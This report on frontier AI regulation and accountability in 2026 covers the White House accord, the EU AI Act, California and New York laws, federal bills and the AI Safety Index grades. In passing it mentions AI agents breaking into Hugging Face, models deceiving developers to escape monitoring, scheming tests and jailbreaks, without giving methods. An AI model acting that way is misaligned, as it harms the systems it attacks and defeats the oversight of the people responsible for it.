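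If that is right, part of the restraint in the second half of 2026 was a response to the government. Anthropic decided to restrict Mythos before the order against Fable 5, so that decision is better evidence of voluntary caution. The motives are hard to separate any further because fear of lawsuits, of regulators and of the danger itself would all have pushed a company towards the same decision. The federal framework is also secret, so the public can't see which steps officials had asked for.

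### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the day after the report about GPT-6.1 Astra, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, describes a single page with four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
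2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports of the team and the auditor and oversees the response.

The accord has no legal force, so for now it is self-regulation, although the White House helped to arrange it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", a phrase in the title of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The text, as reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), says that turning the steps into law "may make sense" as the technology evolves.

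Wang and colleagues concluded from the 2023 commitments that such promises should be precise, suit the companies that make them, and let the public verify them. The accord best meets the second condition, since it concerns companies that train or deploy frontier models, and five of its six signatories are leading developers of them. It is hardly more precise than the 2023 commitments, because it asks for "robust" controls without defining the word. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method.

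The accord is weakest on public verification. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and the accord's four layers do not include publishing the findings. Even a company that hires an excellent auditor could keep an alarming report private, so the accord does not guarantee a fully independent audit. It still improves on the 2023 commitments by giving someone outside the company the job of checking. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains of a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells such assessments, so she has an interest in the answer, but the question is fair because each company picks its own auditor.

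The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. These meetings could make the promises somewhat more precise, but they expose the companies to antitrust risk. According to Crowell & Moring, plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development. Companies may therefore need legal protection from the government to keep promises that require competitors to act together, even when the government doesn't have to enforce those promises.

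Implementation had only just begun by early December. In October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. The White House's AI task force formally adopted its charter the same month (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026). On 3 December task force members met the signatories and agreed on dates (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by then.

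These dates make the accord easier to check than it was in September, since a company will either have hired an auditor by the end of the year or not. As with the Seoul frameworks, though, meeting them shows only that a company has the required arrangement. Each company will decide how demanding its minimum standards are, and the auditor will then judge whether its controls work as the company intended.

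## What AI safety laws require and how they have been enforced

The White House accord sets deadlines for its signatories but no penalties for missing them. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have gone further by enacting laws on frontier AI. Most of these laws require companies to disclose how they manage risk, and only the EU's comes close to requiring them to reduce it.

### The enacted laws

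| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of general-purpose models offered in the EU, with heavier duties for the most capable models | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with revenues above $500 million | Much the same large developers as in California |
| What it demands | Documentation; for the most capable models, also testing, risk mitigation, incident reports and security | A published safety framework, a report with each new model, and incident reports | A published safety framework and incident reports |
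| Who checks | The European Commission | The Attorney General; the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports | The Attorney General and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Start | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

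The EU AI Act sets two tiers of duties for general-purpose models. Any company that offers such a model in the EU must document it, inform the businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, the developer must also test it, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

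The Code of Practice turns these general duties into procedures. Signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They have two days to report an incident in which a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach, and ten days for a death. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

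The European Commission has stronger enforcement powers than officials in California or New York. It can demand documents, appoint outside experts to evaluate a model, and require a company to reduce a serious risk or take the model off the market.

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But it defines these incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so the company probably had no duty to report the attack as a loss of control. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but not in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The reports are exempt from California's public-records law,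 and the public will see only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027.

New York's law follows California's closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in 2025 was much stricter. It would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

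Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to *United States*, a survey of frontier AI rules by Tam, a lawyer. California's legislature considered a similar requirement for SB 53 but left it out. A compliance audit presumably tests whether a company kept its commitments, so its value depends on how much the company committed to. Responsible Care's certificates had the same limitation. Connecticut's narrower law focuses, according to Tam, on internal channels for reporting risks and on protecting whistleblowers.

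Compulsory audits create a market for auditors, who need oversight themselves. Two California bills from 2025 propose different forms of oversight. AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also take reports of auditor misconduct. SB 813, as introduced, would let the Attorney General approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, unlike the obligation in SB 315, but developers would have an incentive to seek it because a certificate would give them a defence if they were sued over harm the model had caused. As in any regulatory market, there is a risk that developers will seek out the most lenient certifier.

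### Duties to disclose and duties to be safe

Almost all the requirements in the California and New York laws concern disclosure. Companies must publish their frameworks and produce model reports and incident reports. They must also follow their own frameworks, which goes further than disclosure but doesn't require their models or safeguards to reach a certain level of safety.

The EU's duties to mitigate systemic risks and maintain adequate cybersecurity are duties to be safe, at least in their wording. Neither the Act nor the Code sets a numerical threshold for them, whereas the Chinese standard requires a 90% pass rate. The Commission could therefore rarely win a case by pointing to a failed test. It would have to show that a company had judged its own risks inadequately, which is harder to prove because the company knows the model best. The ban in New York's original bill would have been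 difficult to enforce for the same reason, because it relied on the word "unreasonable".

### What a fine costs a large developer

For a hypothetical developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, the EU's maximum penalty of 3% would be $1.5 billion, or about 11 days of revenue. California's maximum of $1 million would be 0.002% of annual revenue, or about ten minutes' worth. New York's maximum of $3 million for a repeated violation would be about half an hour's worth.

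Suppose skipping a required precaution lets this developer release a model a month early and earn an extra $500 million. The EU's maximum fine would make that unprofitable if the developer had more than a one-in-three chance of having to pay it. California's fine would make it unprofitable only if the Attorney General could prove more than 500 separate violations.

This comparison somewhat overstates how much stronger the EU's penalties are than California's. The EU's 3% is a maximum, the Commission must keep any fine proportionate, and a first offender would probably pay much less. The comparison also omits other consequences of a California lawsuit, in which the state could obtain internal documents and customers could learn that the company had misled them. These consequences may worry a company more than the fine. Still, California's fixed maximum matters less as a company grows, because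 it doesn't rise with revenue as the EU's does.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

No authority appears to have announced a fine under any of these laws by early December 2026. That is weak evidence of leniency, because New York's law had not yet taken effect, the Illinois audits had not begun, and the Commission had held the power to fine developers of general-purpose models for only four months. The Commission can also start with an informal dialogue or a request for documents without announcing either.

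The clearest public accusation came in California in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High for cybersecurity. The group argued that the company's framework therefore required safeguards against the model working against its developer, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI disputed this, according to Fortune, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were needed only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods.

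The dispute shows a strength and a weakness of disclosure laws. Outsiders could make the accusation because OpenAI had published its framework and its assessment of the model. But the case would depend on the meaning of a sentence that OpenAI wrote and could rewrite. A ruling against the company would enforce its promise, whether or not the missing safeguards would have made anyone safer.

An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The FTC has no frontier safety standard to enforce, only general rules against deceptive or unfair business practices.

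### The suspension of Fable 5

In June the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive ordering the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5. This was the most forceful government action of the year, and it did not rest on any of these laws. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reports that Anthropic had to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

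If the hypothetical developer above earned half its revenue from the suspended model, a 20-day suspension would cost it about $1.4 billion, nearly as much as the EU's maximum penalty. The loss would be smaller if customers switched to the company's older models. But the company would start losing revenue immediately, before any court had decided whether it had done anything wrong.

The order was binding because the government could punish a company that ignored it, but the government had not published a safety standard beforehand. Anthropic therefore could not have tested Fable 5 against one before releasing it, and other developers could not learn from the order how to avoid a similar order. Officials with such wide discretion can respond to a danger that no legislature foresaw, but they can also favour one company over another. The Trump administration had banned Anthropic from Pentagon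 contracts in February, which gave the company some reason to suspect hostility. The later restrictions on OpenAI's Sol model are evidence against the idea that the government was only punishing Anthropic, but they do not clarify the standard.

### Federal proposals

Congress has not passed a law on frontier safety. Four proposals attracted the most attention in the second half of 2026, and each would give the federal government some power to stop a dangerous model.

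| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Treatment of state law | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary | As introduced, overrides state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | In the House; one sponsor is rewriting it |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | The federal government, subject to challenge in court | Overrides state AI laws | No published text; talks stalled in September |
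| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Overrides some state laws on the same three subjects as the FRONTIER Act | A private draft that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress |
| Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer outline | The federal government, in an emergency | Lets states adopt stronger rules | An outline, with the bill's text still to come |

**The FRONTIER Act.** Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the most detailed of these bills in July. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that a developer's duties would grow with its size. All developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents. Those with gross revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending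 over three years would also have to publish a framework and have an independent auditor check each year whether they followed it. Each violation could cost a developer up to $1 million per day.

For the hypothetical developer, a single violation that lasted a year could therefore cost $365 million, or 0.7% of its revenue. That is much less than the EU's maximum but 365 times California's. The bill also counts any loss of control as a critical safety incident, even if no one is injured, so a developer would have a clearer duty to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Unlike the White House accord, it would require publication of a redacted version of each audit report.

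The *FRONTIER Act*, a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require developers with revenues above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years to hire an independent verification organisation. This private body, licensed by the Commerce Department, would judge whether the developer's precautions achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines precautions as acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is.

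This is closer to a safety standard than anything in the state laws, but it could permit a great deal of risk. Suppose a model was expected to bring $300 billion in benefits and carried a 1% chance of a catastrophe costing $20 trillion. The expected loss would be $200 billion, so the model would pass. Those who gained from it might not be the ones harmed by a catastrophe. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate that probability either, and at 2% the model would fail.

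The bill requires the department to revoke a verifier's licence if models it verified fail to achieve acceptable mitigation, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out. This gives a verifier a reason to be strict that an ordinary paid auditor lacks, although the department would still need to recognise the failure.

The bill would adapt poorly to more efficient training methods, because the department may raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. If a small company found a way to train a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, as happened in a milder form with o1-mini, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

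The bill would also replace the kind of discretion officials used in June with a procedure. If the Commerce Secretary preliminarily determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could issue a provisional order restricting it for up to 45 days. The company would normally receive notice and a chance to fix the problem first. It could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have to decide within another 30. A final order would need a written finding and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it based on new evidence.

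Violating an order could bring a fine of $10 million a day, about 7% of the hypothetical developer's daily revenue of $137 million. The fine alone might not stop the developer from selling a very profitable model, but the prospect of up to ten years in prison for a wilful violation probably would.

The company's protection is limited because, apart from constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. A suspension of nearly three weeks, like the one in June, could begin and end without any judge examining the evidence. The Secretary would have to notify Congress within three days, but would have to publish only final orders, their renewals and decisions to rescind an order.

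The bill makes this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could still try to use export controls by citing another national-security concern. A court would then have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

In September, Senate Republican leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar discussed a different approach. Stan reported that their draft would have created a duty of care, requiring companies to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the Commerce Secretary might also be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps.

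A duty of care requires companies to be safe, and it adapts to new technology because what counts as reasonable can change. But it leaves companies unsure what they must do until an official or a court tells them. In the Senate talks, negotiators disagreed over who should run the safety tests, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

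If Anthropic's draft bill keeps the scope of the framework the company published in June, it would apply only to companies that build very large models and have either more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. Those companies would have to test their models, publish safety plans and admit outside evaluators. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, D.C., that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The bill would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model.

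The FRONTIER Act lets the government issue an order and defend it afterward, whereas Anthropic's bill would require the government to convince a judge first. Requiring a judge's approval would protect companies from arbitrary orders, which Anthropic has particular reason to want after the events of June. It would also slow the government's response when a model was already causing harm, and judges have little experience weighing evidence about what a model might do. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, Yeni Şafak reports.

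On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline of further requirements, including risk assessments before training, evaluators with "employee-like access" and safety thresholds that a company must meet before going further. He also suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. This matters for the race argument because it would set a common limit on pace. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

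Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, released an outline for AI safety legislation on 19 November. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) proposes safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks, civil penalties and emergency authority over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Its clearest difference from the other three proposals is on state law. Jacobs calls the plan "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy wants Utah and other states to be able to set their own safeguards.

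### Whether state laws would survive

Preemption has divided supporters of federal rules more than any technical question. In June, Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). DLA Piper concluded in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft could override three state laws on frontier developers. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but worse than nothing as written because of its effect on the states.

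The FRONTIER Act narrowed the override to risk disclosure, independent auditing and incident reporting. It would leave states free to protect children, apply general laws and regulate the people who use AI. But the California, New York and Illinois laws mostly cover those three subjects, and Trahan's summary names all three laws as targets. The bill also dropped the three-year limit, so the override would last until Congress changed it.

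The bill could also leave a gap, because large developers would have a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks, while the section on state laws contains no such delay. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on frontier AI auditing, supports the bill but wants state laws to remain until their federal replacements are ready, according to a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

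The bill's wording could also lead to lawsuits. It bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. California could argue that its obligations are not new, since they took effect in January 2026. The sponsors' stated aim weakens that argument, but a court might give more weight to the text.

Industry argues for a single national rule on the grounds that companies can't easily follow 50 different ones. At a December debate described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, the head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, said that inconsistent requirements burden small businesses most and may drive some services out of certain states. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replied that states have acted because Congress has not. He objected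 even to a three-year override of state laws, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI".

The association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, a figure that rests on the association's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, and the association counted 131 enacted in 2025 alone. The frontier laws probably account for little of the total, because they apply to a handful of very large developers and New York copied much of its law from California.

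The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a statement that federal law can implicitly override state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the agency lacks the power to override state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

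Such pressure can work without a court ruling. The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's law, and in May, before any judge had decided the cases, the state replaced it with a weaker law that relies on notices. In Utah, Fiefia's bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent, but the White House then called it "unfixable" and it died in the state Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Fiefia plans to bring it back.

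Trahan changed her position after the November elections. On 19 November she released a revised summary of the FRONTIER Act with what she calls floor preemption, under which a state law would survive if it protected people more than the federal law. This answers the states' main objection, but someone would have to decide which law is more protective. For example, if a state required reports of injuries within three days and the federal law required reports of every loss of control within 15 days, each law would be stronger in one respect.

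Anthropic's position has also moved. In June it declared that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate", and Yeni Şafak considers the company's later draft a contradiction of that statement. This is true only if the draft is not itself a strong federal law. Bullock judges the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which makes Anthropic's position harder to defend but doesn't settle whether the draft is strong enough.

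### After the November 2026 elections

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027. Unfinished bills expire with the old Congress, so the FRONTIER Act will have to be reintroduced, and its sponsors may no longer agree on it. The roundup cites a Politico report that Trahan might proceed without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes. These include wider incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors.

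The Republicans who negotiated the Senate draft no longer lead a majority, but the idea behind it may return. Cruz told reporters in November that he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. The Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer outline fits the new majority better than the original FRONTIER Act does, because it has a Republican sponsor and leaves the states free to go further. Anthropic's draft still needs members of Congress to adopt it.

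These proposals now compete with stricter ones. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. A bill from Representative Ted Lieu would require companies to remain technically able to shut down their systems. On 4 December, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus on what the core of a bill should be or whether it should override state law.

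Even a united Democratic party could not pass a law alone. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry, and overriding his veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican members of the House. He might sign a bill that replaced state laws with a single national rule, which his administration has sought since 2025. But Trahan has just weakened that provision, and Jacobs and her co-sponsors reject it.

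## How the AI Safety Index is built and what grades it has given

State laws on frontier AI mostly require companies to publish documents, which helps only if someone reads and compares them. The Future of Life Institute does this about twice a year in its AI Safety Index. The institute can't punish a company for a bad grade. In its two-page summary of the Summer 2026 edition, it says that competition may reward profits over safety, and that it wants to counter this with reputational pressure by making safety practices visible and comparable.

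Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the institute, described a more modest aim when the first edition appeared in 2024. The forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024* quotes him as saying that the purpose was to give companies a reason to improve, "not to shame anybody". He hoped executives would treat the Index as universities treat the U.S. News rankings, which they may dislike but still try to climb.

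### From documents to a letter

For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff first chose the companies, using the public Arena leaderboard of AI models as it stood on 11 April 2026. They also considered whether a company was still investing in frontier models, and they wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten then, but the staff kept it for one more edition because of its sustained investment. Anthropic received a C+ for risk assessment in this edition.

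The staff then chose 37 indicators, 35 of them carried over from the previous edition, and grouped them into six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | What it covers | Examples of indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | How well a company tests its flagship model for dangerous capabilities | Human uplift trials; outside testing before release |
| Current harms | 9 | How models behave in safety benchmarks and in use | User privacy; military use |
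| Safety frameworks | 4 | The quality of the company's published framework | Risk identification; risk governance |
| Existential safety | 4 | Preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities | A strategy for controlling such AI; technical safety research |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Whether the company's structure and culture protect safety | Legal structure; whistleblowing policy |
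| Information sharing | 10 | Openness about models and risks, and conduct towards regulators | Publication of system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model; signing the EU Code |

Some indicators in the last domain concern the institute's own requests and causes. They include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable.

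The staff collected evidence until 3 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect the attack on Hugging Face in July or OpenAI's later pauses. They relied mostly on public material, such as system cards, research papers, benchmark results, interviews with executives and news reports. They preferred companies' own documents, but used investigative journalism for practices that companies had not disclosed.

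The survey is meant to fill gaps in the public record. Its 35 questions cover whistleblowing, outside testing, companies' internal use of new models, and safety teams. The 2026 version also asks whether outside evaluators have financial or other ties to the company they test. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, although xAI had answered the survey for the previous edition.

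All this material goes into grading sheets, which set out the companies' evidence side by side for each indicator. In the sheet on tests for dangerous capabilities, the entry for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 records that Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether the model had crossed the company's threshold for helping to produce known biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic therefore required stronger safeguards, but it judged the model to be below its threshold for novel weapons. The entry also lists the tests behind these decisions, including attempts by nine biology experts and two chemistry experts to get dangerous help from the model. The matching entries for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral read only "Not Mentioned".

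The sheets also summarise related provisions of the EU Code, the California, New York and Illinois laws, and Chinese regulation. The Future of Life Institute included the Chinese material because companies in China tend to respond to government standards and draft rules, while American companies more often publish voluntary commitments. Reviewers may take these rules into account but don't have to grade by them.

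Seven unpaid reviewers received the sheets on 3 June. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; Sharon Li, who studies the reliability of AI systems; Robert Trager, a specialist in international governance; and Sneha Revanur, who founded the advocacy group Encode. Each reviewer graded only the domains within their expertise. They compared each company with a fixed description of what each grade requires, so in principle all nine companies could get the same grade.

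Within a domain, reviewers decide how much each indicator matters, so one might care most about human uplift trials and another about independent audits. In the published comments on Anthropic's risk assessment, for example, one reviewer praised the company's tests of whether a model can do AI research by itself or scheme against its developers, while another comment criticised the company for having "no independent audit and minimal external footprint".

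The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. It converts the letters to numbers and averages them for each domain. If three reviewers had given Anthropic a B-, a C+ and a C+, for example, the average would have been (2.7 + 2.3 + 2.3) / 3, or about 2.43, which falls in the C+ band. The institute then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score, so each domain counts for one sixth, whether it has four indicators or ten.

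### Why the letters don't add up to the score

The scale runs from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F, and Anthropic's six letters convert as follows.

| Domain | Letter | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | 2.3 |
| Current harms | B- | 2.7 |
| Safety frameworks | B- | 2.7 |
| Existential safety | D+ | 1.3 |
| Governance and accountability | B | 3.0 |
| Information sharing | B+ | 3.3 |

These values add up to 15.3, an average of 2.55, but the published score is 2.66. The difference would make sense if the institute calculates the overall score from unrounded domain averages and rounds each average down to a letter grade only for display. A domain average of 2.6 would then appear as a C+, although it is almost a B-. If all six averages were rounded down, Anthropic's overall score could be anything from 2.55 to just under 2.90.

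Meta's figures show that the institute did not round to the nearest letter grade. Meta's letter grades average 1.05, so its score could be at most about 1.26 under that method, but the published score is 1.32. Anthropic's figures alone don't settle the question, because rounding to the nearest letter could also produce its score of 2.66.

The overall grades fit the same rule. Anthropic received a C+, although its score of 2.66 is closer to a B-. OpenAI's 2.28 is just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, and its grade on the scorecard is C, though it appears as C+ in a sentence elsewhere in the report. Rounding to the nearest letter grade would have raised six of the nine overall grades.

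This makes the letters a poor guide to small changes. OpenAI fell from C+ to C between the last two editions because its score dropped by 0.03. An F covers everything below 0.7, so Mistral, with five Fs and a D-, scored 0.33 rather than the 0.12 it would have received if each F counted as zero.

### Grades since 2024

The institute has published four editions. The number of indicators and the panel's members changed each time, so a small change in a company's grade between editions may have nothing to do with its conduct.

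| | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
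| Z.ai (earlier Zhipu) | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | not graded | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | not graded | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | not graded | F (0.33) |

No Winter 2026 edition had appeared by 2 December 2026, when the latest edition mentioned on the Future of Life Institute's home page was Summer 2026. The previous winter's edition came out on 2 December 2025, so another may follow soon.

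The index's first edition found every company's flagship model vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, according to United Nations University's *AI Safety Alert Tech Giants Fail Crucial Safety Test*. Reviewers also judged every company's strategy inadequate for keeping artificial general intelligence safe and under human control.

### What the 2025 editions found

The Summer 2025 edition came out on 17 July and added DeepSeek. The institute's press release, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025), reported incremental progress at some companies but dangerous gaps in how they assess risks and plan to control future systems.

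OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind for second place. Reviewers credited its openness: it had described outside tests of its models more fully, published a detailed specification of how its models should behave, and regularly disclosed malicious uses. It had also answered the survey comprehensively. This gave outsiders more to check, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's models had become safer than Google DeepMind's.

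Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive tests for capabilities linked to large-scale dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. The other four companies might have run such tests, but reviewers could not give credit for unpublished work.

The harshest criticism concerned existential safety. Companies predicted they would build artificial general intelligence within a decade, yet none scored above a D for its plans to control such systems. The Future of Life Institute quotes one reviewer's complaint that "none of the companies has anything like a coherent, actionable plan".

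In the Winter 2025 edition, which added Alibaba Cloud, the companies' scores fell into two groups, with a gap between Google DeepMind in third place (2.08) and xAI in fourth (1.17). The five companies from xAI down were within 0.19 of one another, so their order meant little. The gap between the groups was widest in risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. The Future of Life Institute attributed the gap to limited disclosure, weak evidence of systematic safety work and uneven testing.

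The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave domain grades ranging from Anthropic's A- for information sharing to several Fs. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a B for risk assessment. For existential safety, the top three companies each received a D and the other five an F. Russell said he wanted proof that companies could reduce the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, the standard he gave for nuclear reactors. He complained that they admit the risk could be one in ten, one in five or even one in three, and can neither justify nor improve these figures.

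The edition also compared the companies' practices with newer standards such as the EU Code. Many companies followed parts of these standards, but reviewers found that their efforts often lacked the rigour, measurable criteria or openness that the standards envisage. The reviewers advised Anthropic to replace vague thresholds with quantitative ones and to use more independent evaluators. They wanted Google DeepMind to stop selecting and paying its outside evaluators, and xAI to allow more testing before release than it had for Grok 4.

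Other recommendations went beyond technical safety. Reviewers urged OpenAI to do more to prevent psychosis and suicide among users and to be less adversarial towards alleged victims. They asked OpenAI and Google DeepMind to lobby less against state safety laws. They credited Z.ai with letting outside evaluators publish their results uncensored, and Anthropic with sharing details of its whistleblowing policy and promising to publish it.

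### What changed in Summer 2026

Meta was the only one of the eight companies graded in both of the last two editions whose score rose. Anthropic's score was almost unchanged, while DeepSeek's fell by 0.55 and xAI's by 0.52. The average for the eight dropped from 1.56 to 1.39. Changes to the Index may explain some of that decline. Two reviewers had left the panel and one had joined, and the current-harms domain had new indicators on safety incidents and military use.

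| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
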